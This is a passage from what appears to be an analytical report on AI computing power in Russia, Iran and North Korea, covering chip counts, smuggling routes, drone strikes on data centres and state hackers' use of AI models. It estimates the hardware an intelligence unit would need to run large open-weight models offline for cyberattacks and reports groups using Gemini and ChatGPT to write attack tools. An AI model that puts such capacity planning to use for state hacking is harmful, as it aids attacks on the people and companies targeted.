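|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christofari | Sber | 2019 | 1,200 Nvidia V100 | 32 GB | 75 |
| Lyapunov | Yandex | 2020 | 1,056 Nvidia A100 | 40 GB | 330 |
| Chervonenkis | Yandex | 2021 | 1,560 Nvidia A100 | 80 GB | 490 |
| Galushkin | Yandex | 2021 | 1,088 Nvidia A100 | 80 GB | 340 |
| Christofari Neo | Sber | 2021 | 792 Nvidia A100 | 80 GB | 250 |
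| MSU-270 | Moscow State University | 2023–24 | About 100, probably H100 | 80 GB | 100 |
| Total | | | About 5,800 | | About 1,600 |

The chip counts for the Sber and Yandex machines are calculated from core counts in the Top500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Cores are the small computing units inside a chip. A server with eight A100s counts as 992 cores, so the 193,440 cores listed for Chervonenkis equal 195 servers, or 1,560 A100s.

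The machine's speed implies a similar number of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Russian 400 AI PetaFLOPS Supercomputer for AI Comes Online* puts the peak speed of Russia's fastest ranked machine at about 29.5 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, the high-precision kind that scientists use. An A100 reaches 0.0195 petaflops, so matching that speed would take about 1,500 of them.

Moscow State University has not named the chips in MSU-270. It says only that there are around 100 of them, with a total speed of 400 "AI" petaflops, or about 4 petaflops each. That matches the highest 8-bit speed Nvidia advertises for the H100, which is double the normal peak because Nvidia assumes the chip can skip half the multiplications. If the university used other chips, the true speed could be lower.

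All five older machines date from before the United States and its allies tightened sanctions in 2022, as Huxiu's *消失的大国* (2026) points out. They have since fallen in the world rankings. Chervonenkis fell from 19th in 2021 to 101st by June 2026, according to ServerNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» не пострадали от атак беспилотников* (2026). Its speed has not changed, but other countries have built faster machines and Yandex has struggled to buy new parts.

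Another machine, with more than 360 petaflops, is due by the end of 2026. HSE University in Moscow plans to train language models on it, and the telecoms company Rostelecom will host it. The university counts 4-bit floating-point (FP4) operations, which chips do at least twice as fast as 8-bit ones, so the machine is worth only about 45 to 90 H100e, even though its petaflops figure is close to MSU-270's 400. Neither the A100 nor the H100 supports FP4, so the university must have found newer chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell or Huawei's Ascend 950.

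### Chips that nobody has announced

The Top500 includes only machines whose owners choose to enter them. Russian owners now have good reason not to, since an entry could help American investigators trace smuggled chips and help Ukraine choose targets.

GigaChat 4 is strong evidence that Sber used chips it hasn't disclosed. Sber's two known machines come to 325 H100e, and at 15% of their peak speed, the final training run alone would have taken them about 19 months. Sber released GigaChat 4 only four months after its previous large model. Even at 40% of peak speed, which is very good for such a large run, Sber would have needed about 790 H100s for three months. It also trained the previous model in an 8-bit floating-point format that the V100 and A100 don't support. Sber must have owned or rented a large number of H100s or similar chips.

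Such chips could have come through the Indian pharmaceutical company Shreya Life Sciences. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that it had sent Russia 1,111 of Dell's most powerful AI servers, worth about $300 million, between April and August of that year. Each server holds eight chips. If all were H100s, this one company delivered about 8,900 H100e in five months, more than five times the total in the table. The average price of $270,000 fits a server with eight H100s, but Dell also sells the model with AMD chips. The buyers were Russian trading companies, so it is unclear who uses the servers now.

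Adding these servers to the known machines gives about 10,500 H100e, a rough guess at what Russia has. Other smugglers may have brought in more, and some of the Dell servers may have left Russia or never worked.

Military machines are missing too. The Defence Ministry has a supercomputer at its command centre in Moscow, and the nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov has built its own for decades. Both use them for work suited to 64-bit arithmetic, such as simulations. No public information shows whether they have many AI chips.

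### The official total and the 2030 target

The AI strategy that President Vladimir Putin updated in February 2024 puts the combined power of Russia's supercomputers at 0.073 exaflops in 2022 and sets a target of at least 1 exaflop by 2030. An exaflop is 10^18 operations a second. The strategy doesn't specify the numerical precision of those operations, so it is unclear how much computing power either figure represents.

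The government seems to count 64-bit operations, judging by its starting figure. In 2022 Russia had seven machines in the Top500, and their combined score on the list's 64-bit test was 74 petaflops, or 0.074 exaflops. The official total therefore seems to include little beyond these publicly listed machines, and none of the undisclosed chips.

| If the target of 1 exaflop means | H100s needed at peak speed |
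|---|---|
| 64-bit operations | About 15,000 |
| 8-bit operations | About 500 |

Russia passed the target years ago if it is counted in 8-bit operations. The target is ambitious in 64-bit operations, but these are a poor measure of AI capacity because Nvidia has sharply cut 64-bit speed on some of its newest AI chips. Russia could import thousands of those chips and barely move towards the target. Officials could also make progress look greater by using 4-bit figures, as HSE University does. The university's one small machine would then supply more than a third of an exaflop.

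### How chips reach Russia

Nvidia can't legally sell to Russia, so Russian buyers go through companies in other countries. T-invariant, an independent outlet that covers Russian science, describes in *“Sovereign” AI on Chinese Chips* how Moscow State University got the parts for its MSU-270 supercomputer through a Chinese company. The tender documents listed every component under an invented brand, SOLAR PEAK, but T-invariant found that the technical details of the cables, nodes and modules matched those of Nvidia products.

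This route can supply 100 chips and, judging by the Dell servers, thousands. But it is expensive because buyers pay several intermediaries, and unreliable because they get no support from the manufacturer and may lose their supplier as soon as a journalist or an American official identifies it. Training a model requires thousands of identical chips and fast network equipment to connect them, which is harder to assemble from small grey-market lots.

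The cloud company MWS Cloud calculated that deploying a leading large language model in Russia cost an average of 38.8 million roubles (about $480,000 at October's exchange rate) in the summer of 2026, up from 13.7 million in 2025, CNews reports. MWS Cloud rents out computing power, so it benefits if companies think buying their own is expensive. Part of the rise may reflect larger models that need more memory.

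Many companies make do with much smaller cards. According to bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* (2026), the GPU that Russian companies in one survey used most was Nvidia's A4000. This workstation card has 16 GB of memory, so two of them have 32 GB, the minimum that Local Model Watch gives for a compressed GigaChat 4 37B.

Russian factories can't fill the gap. Manufacturers name each generation of chipmaking after a length in nanometres, and smaller numbers are newer. Mikron, the leading Russian chipmaker, reliably produces chips at 180 to 90 nanometres, while Huawei's Ascends use a 7-nanometre process and Nvidia's H100 a 4-nanometre one. Russia hopes to reach 65 nanometres by 2030, which Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* puts roughly 25 years behind the leading edge. In January 2026 Sber bought 41.9% of Element,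 which makes about half of Russia's microelectronics, for 27 billion roubles. But Element makes parts for weapons and industrial equipment, so the stake won't help GigaChat this decade.

### Sber's wait for Huawei chips

China is the only country that makes competitive AI chips and might openly sell them to Russia. On 20 May 2026, during Putin's visit to Beijing, Gref told Russian state television that Sber hoped to use Chinese chips for GigaChat. He did not say which chips (Bryanski, 2026, *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia's GigaChat AI model*). The obvious candidate is Huawei's Ascend 950.

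Huawei can't make enough Ascend chips even for China. ByteDance alone had committed to buying $5.6 billion worth of the 950PR, and Alibaba and Tencent were also ordering. Huawei has a commercial reason to serve these customers first, because they buy huge quantities every year. It also has a political reason, because a chip sent to Russia can't replace an Nvidia chip in China. Chinese banks may also hesitate to handle payments from Sber, because the United States can punish foreign banks that deal with sanctioned Russian ones.

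Still, Russia would not need many chips. If Huawei sold Sber 10,000 950PRs, just over 1% of the number it planned for 2026, Russia would gain about 5,000 H100e, three times as much as all the machines in the table combined. The Chinese leadership could approve a sale of that size as a political favour, and it would barely reduce the supply to Chinese companies.

By early December 2026, neither Sber nor Huawei had announced a delivery of Huawei chips to Sber, and there is no public record of one. Sber's instructions for GigaChat 4, from late November, still recommend Nvidia's H100s. The same month, CNews' *Россия ищет замену Nvidia* compared Chinese accelerators for Russian buyers and described those buyers as severely short of chips. An unannounced delivery is possible, since both companies are under American sanctions and have little to gain from publicity.

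Another Russian bank, the state-controlled VTB, began installing Chinese GPUs in March 2026, T-invariant reports, and its deputy head said they ran reliably and needed few changes to the bank's systems. VTB has not disclosed the manufacturer or the number of chips. It uses them to run models for tasks such as speech recognition, text analysis and digital assistants. An engineer who knows how Russia's leading supercomputers were built told T-invariant that running existing models on Chinese chips is feasible but that creating new ones is much harder. DeepSeek had the same experience with Huawei's chips.

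### Drone strikes on data centres

Russia also has to protect the chips it has. On 8 October 2026, Ukrainian drones started a fire at Yandex's data centre in Sasovo, a town about 300 km south-east of Moscow, and shut it down completely. The site housed the supercomputers Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). It had about half of the computing power in the table.

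It is unclear whether the drones were aimed at the data centre or at the machine-tool plant on the same grounds. But Russia had been attacking Ukrainian data centres since 23 September and had damaged or destroyed those of at least eight companies, so Ukraine had an obvious motive to retaliate. Within a week, drones had also hit Yandex's sites in Kaluga and Vladimir, where the company kept Galushkin. The attacks fully or partly stopped three of Yandex's five data centres, according to BFM.ru's *Дроны вновь атаковали российскую IT-инфраструктуру* (2026).

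On the night of 14 October, drones attacked a Sber data centre in Balakovo, near one of Russia's largest nuclear power stations. CNews reports that Sber confirmed the attack and said all its services were working normally. It is not publicly known whether the data centre holds any of the chips that train or run GigaChat.

Yandex's three machines apparently survived the attacks. On 26 October the company announced that they were undamaged, had already been moved to new sites and would soon start work there, according to Kommersant. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, and Yandex wants to reassure its customers and shareholders. Russian reporting on the attacks also calls for some caution, because two news agencies removed the mention of drones from Yandex's statement or left it out of their reports, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack*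 (2026). If the company's account is true, it lost several weeks of computing but no chips. Yandex expects repairs to the Sasovo building to take up to a year, Antipov reports.

The strikes showed how concentrated Russian computing is. Most commercial data centres are in or around Moscow, where the customers and network connections are, and Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir are all within about 300 km of the city. Training is especially vulnerable because it requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so they usually sit in one building. A strike on that building would stop the whole run, and sanctions would make it very hard to replace destroyed chips.

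Data centres outside Cold War bunkers can cope with power cuts and small fires but have no defence against drones, according to Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex*. Russia's digital minister, Shadaev, told a conference in November that new data centres "need to dig in" and suggested former coal mines, according to Trapnell's *Russia Maps Out New Data Center Plans* (2026).

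The plan is at an early stage. Putin has ordered the government to approve a programme by the end of 2026 for data centres in coal regions, mainly Kemerovo in Siberia and Yakutia farther east, according to Telecompaper's *Russia to deploy data centres in coal-mining regions of Siberia*. The Russian magazine Profile reports that the governor of Kemerovo has proposed using worked-out open pits up to 300 metres deep. An open pit has no roof, so it would protect servers much less than a mine tunnel. Kemerovo's location, about 3,000 km east of Moscow, may protect them more.

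New data centres won't relieve Russia's chip shortage. NV's *Fire erupts at Russia's Sasta plant and Yandex data center* (2026) puts the capacity of Yandex's Sasovo data centre at 12 megawatts. Not counting the power needed for cooling, that would run more than 9,000 H100s, nearly as many as Russia may have in total.

### Training the next GigaChat

Russia's chip shortage is most severe for training. GigaChat 4 took about 2.5 times as much computing power to train as its predecessor. If Sber increased computing power by the same factor again, the final training run would need about 5,200 H100s for three months, running at 15% of their peak 8-bit speed.

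Memory is not the obstacle. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the machine has to store the weights along with information about how to adjust them:

708 billion × 16 bytes ≈ 11,300 GB

That would fit on about 142 cards with 80 GB each. Sber needs thousands of cards for their speed.

To get 5,200 H100e, Sber would have to use about half of the 10,500 that Russia might have. If the Dell servers went to many different companies, or if Sber has to keep most of its chips for its customers, the run would take much longer. With better engineering that ran the chips at 40% of peak speed, about 2,000 H100s would be enough. Sber could also increase the model's size by less, or keep it the same size and train it for longer on hacking, programming or other agent tasks. Even then, Sber would need chips for experiments, and a successful drone strike during a run could set it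 back by months.

### Serving the public

Russia has enough chips to give its population chatbots, though not to give everyone its largest model. Huxiu, citing a ranking by the American investment firm a16z, reports that the Yandex browser with the Alice AI assistant has 71 million monthly users. If each of them used 10,000 tokens a day, running a model like GigaChat 4, which has 41 billion active parameters, would take about 2,250 H100s working around the clock at 15% of their peak. A model like GigaChat 4 37B, which has 4 billion active parameters, would take about 220.

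Actual demand must be far lower, because many of these people use only the browser and few chat every day. But a company needs spare capacity for the busiest hours, so Sber and Yandex have a strong reason to answer most questions with small models and keep the large ones for paying customers.

Businesses are competing for the same chips. In the first half of 2026, use of GPUs in the Russian cloud was about six times as high as a year earlier, according to a study by the cloud provider Reg.Oblako, summarised in ServerNews' *Спрос на GPU-инфраструктуру в России за год взлетел в шесть раз* (2026). The study measures how much customers used rather than how many chips Russia had, so part of the growth may come from cards that previously stood idle. There was little spare capacity after the strike on Sasovo. Yandex warned its cloud customers that they might be unable to create new resources and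 advised them to move their work elsewhere, according to Antoniuk's *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (2026).

### Running models for the intelligence services

A large open-weight model for spies or hackers needs very little of this hardware. GLM-5.3 takes up about 377 GB at 4 bits per parameter, and Kimi K3, the base of the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro, takes up 1,560 GB. The number of copies that each known machine could hold depends on the memory in its servers:

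| Machine | Eight-card servers | Memory per server | Copies of GLM-5.3 | Or copies of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis | 195 | 640 GB | 195 | 65 |
| Galushkin | 136 | 640 GB | 136 | 45 |
| Lyapunov | 132 | 320 GB | 66 | 22 |
| Christofari Neo | 99 | 640 GB | 99 | 33 |
| MSU-270 | About 12 | 640 GB | 12 | 4 |

The A100s are old, but for this job that only makes them slow. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for one attempt on its simulated company network. Three of Christofari Neo's servers could process that many with Kimi K3 in about two and a half hours, or five if the software used 16-bit arithmetic. Either would be fast enough for an attack that lasts days or weeks. Ten copies of the model would take up less than a third of the machine.

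The state could get this capacity without buying anything, because it controls Sber and has great influence over Yandex. The MSU-270 supercomputer would suit secret work even better. T-invariant's sources say that only a small circle can use it, and that even the specialists who built the university's earlier supercomputers have no access. It was built for an institute directed by Katerina Tikhonova, Putin's daughter. None of this shows that hackers use the machine, but its 100 or so chips could hold four copies of Kimi K3, and few people would know if hackers were using them.

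A unit that wanted its own hardware could get enough of it by paying grey-market prices. Together, three servers with eight H100s each draw about 30 kilowatts, roughly as much as a dozen electric kettles. They would fit in the server room of an ordinary office, and Ukrainian planners would have little chance of finding the building. The Dell servers cost $270,000 on average in 2024, and at that price three would cost about $800,000. Prices are probably higher now, but an intelligence service can afford them.

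## Iran: the national AI platform, sanctions and war damage

Iran has no AI developer comparable to Sber. Its main attempt to do without foreign providers is the national AI platform, which the government developed with Sharif University of Technology in Tehran and promised to open to everyone by March 2026. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and on 6 April an airstrike destroyed servers at Sharif. There is no public sign that the full release took place. But Iranian hackers don't depend on the platform, because they can download better models.

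### The platform and its GPU farm

Hossein Afshin, Iran's vice president for science and technology, presented a prototype of the national AI platform on 15 March 2025. A team of 100 had built it in five months, according to *Iran launches national AI platform, smart pathway*, an article from CISTC, a government body for scientific cooperation. Iran International's *Iran unveils national AI platform prototype* (2025) lists its parts as GPU servers, language models, agents and applications for particular industries. An official at the ceremony said the platform used no foreign company's API and would keep working if the internet were cut, because it runs on Iran's domestic network.

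Afshin planned to test the platform for three months, admit specialists and companies within six months, release a public test version in September 2025 and finish in March 2026. To serve the public, the platform needed a "GPU farm", a data centre with many GPUs. Officials announced the farm's opening several times.

| Date of the announcement | What officials promised |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Iran's first GPU data centre would open in "early 2025" |
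| March 2025 | The equipment was installed and would start work within days |
| Summer 2025 | All the GPUs would be online by late September |

Two accounts of the March ceremony differ on whether the GPU farm was already working. In one, Afshin expected it to start within days. The other, CISTC's *Iran embarks on AI development with national open-source platform*, says the farm had made the platform's development possible. Perhaps only a few of the GPUs were running. By the summer Afshin was warning of another slight delay because of "the country's circumstances", according to Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September*. He probably meant the war with Israel that June.

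Officials have not disclosed which chips the farm received or how many. The clearest evidence of modern chips in Iran comes from *The High Performance Computing Research Center (HPCRC)* (2025), by Amirkabir University of Technology, another Tehran university. The centre rents out computing power and, citing government statistics, says it has 60% of the Iranian market for such services. In October 2025 it also said it was the country's only public provider of Nvidia H200s.

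If that is true, at least a few H200s had reached Iran despite the sanctions, and the national GPU farm was not offering H200s to the public a month after Afshin's September deadline. The farm may have had older chips or reserved its capacity for the government. Amirkabir doesn't say how many H200s it has, and one server would be enough to justify the claim.

### Where the models come from

Officials call the platform independent because it sends no requests to foreign companies, but Iranians may not have trained its models. Hossein Asadi, who represented Sharif in the project, said the developers had used an open-source framework, according to Recorded Future's *Iran’s AI Ambitions* (2025). A framework may be only the software that runs a model, and nobody has publicly named the models the platform uses.

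The platform's models were probably foreign open-weight models. At the March 2025 ceremony, Afshin announced a large Persian language model as a separate, future project, so the platform presumably had no such model of its own yet. A few months earlier, he had reviewed progress on a "native" model at Tarbiat Modares University in Tehran. There is no public sign that either project has produced a finished model.

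Every Persian model whose origin is known is based on a foreign one. The Iranian company Part AI has published six open models, including Persian versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and of BERT, an older Google model that analyses text. Rakhsh AI, an Iranian chatbot, answers in natural Persian, makes images and runs on the domestic internet, according to The National's *Smart drones and smuggled chips*. A small team built it, so they most likely adapted existing models too.

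Adapting a small model takes little hardware. Llama 3.1's smallest version has 8 billion parameters. If a company trained it on another 100 billion tokens, as Russia's T-Bank did in the first stage of its Qwen adaptation, the work would require:

6 × 8 billion × 100 billion ≈ 4.8 × 10^21 operations

One server with eight H200s, which are as fast as H100s, could finish in a little over three weeks at 15% of its peak 8-bit speed. Training a model like GigaChat 4 from scratch takes about a thousand times as much compute.

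Models with better Persian would be of limited help to hackers, because their targets mostly read English, Hebrew or Arabic, which large foreign models already write well. Persian matters more for monitoring Iranians. In November 2026 state television claimed that an Iranian researcher had built a system that recognises speech in Persian phone calls better than Google's does (Press TV's *Iranian researcher develops homegrown AI technology to understand Persian telephone conversations* (2026)). A security service could use such a system to transcribe recorded calls, then sort the transcripts with a language model on its own server. There is no public evidence that a security service uses this system.

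### What the airstrikes destroyed

The strike of 6 April hit the Information and Communication Technology Center at Sharif University of Technology. In an open letter (2026), the university's president reported that the strike had destroyed servers, other digital infrastructure and several decades of research data. An economics professor there told the Associated Press that all the university's web services were down, according to Arab Times' *Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (2026).

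The letter describes the centre as civilian and does not mention the national platform. But The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026) reports that the data centre supported the platform and other digital services. Israel had announced that it would attack what it called military infrastructure inside Iranian universities. The European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan had already sanctioned Sharif over its work on military and missile projects. Al Jazeera reported that the university presented the strike as an attack on Iran's progress and AI learning.

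In June 2026 the government acknowledged that the attacks had damaged the platform, but said its software core had survived and that it would rebuild computing capacity with private companies. The claim about the software is credible, because programs and model weights fit on a few disks and teams normally keep copies elsewhere. Chips are much harder to replace. The government has not published a list of what it lost, so it is unclear whether the GPU farm was at Sharif or how many of its cards still work.

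Besides Sharif, American or Israeli forces reportedly hit a data centre in Tehran in March (NDTV). The war did $335 million of direct damage to the IT sector, according to Iran Daily's *US-Israeli war inflicts ‘$335m direct damage’ on IT sector*. After a ceasefire on 8 April, fighting resumed in the summer. By 22 July American forces had struck Iran on 12 consecutive nights and were again blockading it by sea, according to CENTCOM (2026), the American military command for the region. The United States also attacked an Iranian data centre in response to Iranian strikes on data centres in neighbouring countries (Goldman, 2026, *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*).

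The fighting had stopped again by early December, when Iran's security chief threatened to strike AI data centres if the war resumed, according to *Iran threatens to attack AI data centers* (Warwick, 2026). An exchange of strikes would put Iran's own few large computing sites at risk.

Some AI work has continued. Press TV's *Sharif University launches energy AI center to boost industrial efficiency* (2026) reports a new centre at the university, which the airstrike had hit less than eight months earlier. In September the speaker of parliament sent the president a national AI development law to implement, according to the Iranian channel Al-Alam. On 2 December President Masoud Pezeshkian called for practical uses of AI, according to Press TV's *Pezeshkian urges practical deployment of AI to boost productivity* (2026). None of these announcements includes a count of working chips or a date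 for reopening the platform.

### Chip prices, blocked clouds and power cuts

The National reported in December 2025 that Nvidia can't legally sell chips to Iran and that Iranian buyers have paid about three times the world price for them on the grey market. It also reported that Amazon, Google and Microsoft block their cloud services in Iran, so a company there can't simply rent their servers instead.

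Tripling the price shrinks an already small budget. In January 2025 Iran's National Development Fund agreed to give AI projects $15.6 million and lend them another $100 million. If an H200 costs about $31,000 elsewhere and $93,000 in Iran, the money goes much less far:

| If all of it went on H200s | At $31,000 each | At $93,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| The $15.6 million in grants | About 500 | About 170 |
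| Grants and loans together | About 3,700 | About 1,240 |

These figures leave no money for servers, buildings, electricity or salaries. Even then, 1,240 H200s running at 15% of their peak speed would take about five months to complete one training run the size of GigaChat 4's. Iranian officials had spoken of investing $20 billion in AI.

The real price could be higher or lower. The Chinese military-linked university paid about $61,500 each for two H200s in October 2026, so grey-market prices in China, which has far better access to chips than Iran, may already be twice the assumed world price. War has probably also raised costs in Iran since The National's report. Most of Iran's imported hardware came through the United Arab Emirates, with more from China, Turkey and India, according to a European Union report that Iran International cites. Iran has since attacked data centres in the Emirates,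 and the American blockade has made shipping riskier.

A blockade hurts a national data centre far more than a hacking unit, which could bring in a single server from Turkey by truck. Iran may also hope for help from Beijing. Press TV's *Iran joins founding states of World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that Iran is a founding member of this new Chinese-backed body. Membership does not entitle Iran to chips, however, and China is short of them itself.

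Domestic chip production won't help Iran for many years. In December 2024 Afshin announced the Sahand project, which is supposed to make very pure silicon wafers, the discs on which factories build chips. Recorded Future found a new two-million-square-foot building near a silica plant in the same area. But Iran would still need factories that can print modern processors on the wafers, and even Russia, which has a much larger chip industry, can't do that.

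Electricity is the other main constraint. Experts cited by The National describe an ageing grid with frequent cuts and too little steady power for large data centres. The war made this worse. Iranian power stations burn mostly gas, and Iran International reported that the country faced the winter with a third of its gas capacity lost. A data centre with thousands of chips can't easily work around the cuts, but a small diesel generator can power one eight-card server.

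### Shutdowns and privileged access

On 28 February the authorities cut most of the country off from the global internet, and traffic fell to about 2% of its prewar level. After the ceasefire in April they gradually let selected users back on. By late May the shutdown was in its third month, the longest anywhere since Libya's in 2011, according to the RFE/RL article *Iran Is Aiming To Use Chinese Technology To Permanently Throttle Internet Access*. A business official estimated the direct cost at up to $40 million a day.

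The same article says the exceptions were people connected to the regime, who had "white Internet", and wealthier customers, who could buy a service called "Internet Pro". A member of Iran's cyberspace council said the country had also imported Chinese equipment to make such limits permanent. Two weeks earlier, a deputy communications minister had argued that Iran's domestic market is too small for the country to copy the Chinese model.

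The restrictions mainly affected links abroad, while domestic banking, messaging and health services kept working, Financial Tribune reports. Many large businesses had moved their databases to Iranian data centres after disruptions the previous winter. So an Iranian organisation with a model on a domestic server could have used it throughout the shutdown, while most ordinary users of ChatGPT or DeepSeek lost access. The national platform was meant for this situation, but there is no public account of anyone using it during the more than five weeks of blackout before the strike.

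State hackers are among the people most likely to have privileged internet access, so a shutdown affects them less than it affects ordinary Iranians. They need a connection anyway to reach foreign targets, but a local model would still have advantages. With most of the country offline, foreign intelligence agencies can more easily watch the remaining connections abroad, and frequent requests to a foreign AI service would add to that traffic. Hackers could also keep using a local model to sort documents and write code if bombs or another government order cut their connection.

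A shutdown makes it harder to get new weights. The table gives the download time at two steady speeds:

| Model | Size | At 10 megabits a second | At 100 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 35-billion-parameter Qwen, 4-bit | 17.5 GB | 4 hours | 23 minutes |
| GLM-5.3, 4-bit | 377 GB | 3.5 days | 8 hours |
| Kimi K3 | 1,560 GB | 14 days | 35 hours |

This is at most a nuisance for a user with privileged access. A team without it would have trouble downloading large files, especially if the connection kept failing. Someone could instead copy the files onto a drive abroad and carry it home, since even Kimi K3 fits on two terabytes. Such trips take planning, so a team that relied on them would probably update its models a few times a year and miss some improvements in between.

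### What Recorded Future found

Recorded Future, an American company that sells threat intelligence, has assessed Iran's use of AI twice. Its analysts express their confidence with terms such as "likely" (a probability above 55%), "very likely" (above 80%) and "almost certainly" (above 95%). These percentages come from American intelligence agencies, whose scale the company seems to follow roughly.

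The April 2025 assessment concluded that economic isolation and government control "almost certainly" hindered Iranian AI, and that Iran would "likely" turn to China and Russia for help. It also concluded that Iranian hackers would "very likely" use generative AI more and more. The assessment drew largely on speeches, press releases, academic journals and news reports, and warned that these sources lacked details of specific models and how Iran was using them.

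The analysts had better evidence for the effects of government control. A council that answers to the Supreme Leader reviewed 18,000 documents for signs of Western influence before approving a national AI organisation in 2024. Less than a year later, an Iranian news agency reported that the government might dissolve the organisation. The analysts also thought that state projects such as the national platform "likely" took scarce researchers away from more advanced work.

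The second assessment, Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026), covers January to June 2026 and has much more evidence from actual attacks. It concludes that AI "almost certainly" improved Iran's cyber capabilities, and that it "very likely" sped up what Iran's hackers already did without giving them new abilities. Recorded Future saw the clearest benefit in propaganda and could not confirm that Iran had used AI on the battlefield.

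| Group | Evidence of AI use | Model named |
|---|---|---|
| APT42 | Google saw it write and debug tools and invent personas for phishing | Gemini |
| Ababil of Minab | Reportedly refined a script for deleting a company's databases | ChatGPT |
| MuddyWater | Emojis in the code of a new backdoor | None for this backdoor |
| Dust Specter | Emojis and unusual characters in two malicious programs | None |
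| RedKitten | Several traces of AI-written code | None |
| Nimbus Manticore | Coding patterns in a backdoor | None |

The cases without a named model are weaker evidence. AI models often put emojis in the messages that help programmers find errors, and programmers rarely do, so an emoji there suggests that a model wrote the code but doesn't show which one. MuddyWater could have used Gemini, which Google had earlier caught it trying out, or a Qwen model on its own computer.

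RedKitten targeted Iranian activists with files that supposedly listed protesters killed in January. The security company HarfangLab judged that AI had helped the attackers work quickly but couldn't make up for their hasty assembly and poor technical understanding.

Ababil of Minab, a group probably tied to Iran's intelligence ministry, attacked an American vehicle-tracking company on 11 April, when the internet shutdown still kept most Iranians offline. If the group used ChatGPT around that date, its members must have had privileged internet access, used a satellite connection or worked from another country. In each case, neither the shutdown nor OpenAI's ban on Iranian users would have stopped them.

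### What one or two servers could host

An Iranian security service could fairly easily host a strong open-weight model. Eight H200s in one server have about 1,130 GB of memory. Supermicro's *Building Telco AI Factories for Sovereign AI* (2025) lists 36 terabytes for 256 chips, which is the same amount per chip. The prices below cover only the chips, at $93,000 each.

| Chips | Memory | Largest suitable model | Price of the chips in Iran |
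|---|---|---|---|
| Two H200s | 282 GB | Qwen3-235B at 8 bits | About $190,000 |
| One server with eight H200s | 1,128 GB | GLM-5.3 at 8 bits | About $740,000 |
| Two servers with eight H200s each | 2,256 GB | Kimi K3 | About $1.5 million |

Older cards would also work. Eight 80 GB A100s could hold GLM-5.3 in memory if it were quantized to 4 bits, and one gaming card is enough to run a small Qwen model.

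A service might not have to import hardware. The Revolutionary Guard, the military force behind several of these hacking groups, has its own universities and technology parks, and Sharif has close ties to the Guard. Amirkabir already rents out H200s over the domestic network. If one of these institutions gave a hacking unit a server, outsiders would be unlikely to notice, though the institution's staff might. The unit would also risk losing the server in another strike on a university.

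Small amounts of hardware can matter militarily even when they can't support a large language model. Shilov (2026), in *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI*, reports that the company trained its system on just 16 chips, or two servers. It later sold Iran a satellite, which Iran used to target American bases in Saudi Arabia and Jordan. The chips belonged to the Chinese company, and recognising objects in pictures takes far less computing than a chatbot.

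Keeping a server running may be harder than buying one. Iran can't send a broken card back to Nvidia, and a spare H200 costs another $93,000. The service would also need engineers who can set up a large model across eight cards. Iran trains many good engineers, but The National reports that young AI specialists have increasingly been leaving the country. Running a small model on a laptop or gaming card avoids most of these problems, and an ordinary programmer can install one in an afternoon.

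No public evidence shows that Iranian state hackers run their own AI models. Investigators have named only Gemini and ChatGPT as models the hackers used, but they would have had little chance of spotting a model on a private server. The hackers may also have had little reason to run their own while they could still get American accounts. If those accounts became hard to get, a small model would be the quickest replacement. Running a large one would depend mainly on whether their superiors gave them a server.

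## North Korea: few chips, and small models on hackers' own machines

The best public evidence that state hackers run AI on their own machines comes from North Korea. In August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians reported that Kimsuky, an espionage group under North Korea's military intelligence agency, had set up three programs for running language models locally. It is unclear which models the group ran or how often, but running models this way needs so little hardware that a national chip shortage would hardly have hindered it.

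### What Genians found

Genians spent months tracking the group and analysing logs from the infrastructure it used to control infected computers. The hackers also used these machines to develop software, manage stolen data and study AI.

| Program | Traces in the logs | What they indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama | A pair of key files | Someone started the program at least once |
| GPT4All | Installer, program folder, document-search database | Someone installed it and apparently set up document search |
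| Msty | Installer and the component that runs local models | Someone installed it |

The key files are the clearest sign of use. When Ollama starts for the first time, it creates a pair of cryptographic keys that identify that copy of the program. Downloading the installer doesn't create them, so someone must have launched Ollama. The keys don't show that anyone loaded a model or asked it a question.

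The database belongs to a GPT4All feature that answers questions using the user's own documents. The program finds relevant passages in them and passes these to the model along with the question. A spy with thousands of stolen emails could ask which ones mention a certain embassy. Genians concludes that the group tried to connect documents it held to a model, but doesn't say what was in the database, which could have been stolen files or a few test pages.

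In *The Offline Turn*, the blogger cyberwarrior76 goes further and treats it as fact that Kimsuky searches stolen files this way. The blogger relies partly on a sentence in which an operator asked someone or something to check material for wallet details and passwords. Genians recovered the sentence but found no record of the operator sending it to an AI model.

Genians also looked for signs that the group was training models, but found no large training datasets or fine-tuned models. It judged that the group was at a stage of research and learning. The hackers had saved Korean blog posts for programmers, including one on running a language model from the programming language C# and one on extracting text from recordings.

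All this comes from one company, Genians, and Reuters could not verify it independently, according to Aaj News' *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says*. Genians sells software that detects such attacks, so it benefits from alarm about them. But it is restrained in describing the hackers as learners, and it gives file names specific enough for other investigators to look for on other machines.

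Ollama, GPT4All and Msty are ready-made programs by other developers that run models the user downloads separately. Headlines about the discovery can give the impression that Kimsuky made its own models. *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools for Cyberattacks, Report Says* (2026), a Reuters story published by Asharq Al-Awsat, opens by saying that the group "built large language model tools".

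### Which models and which hardware

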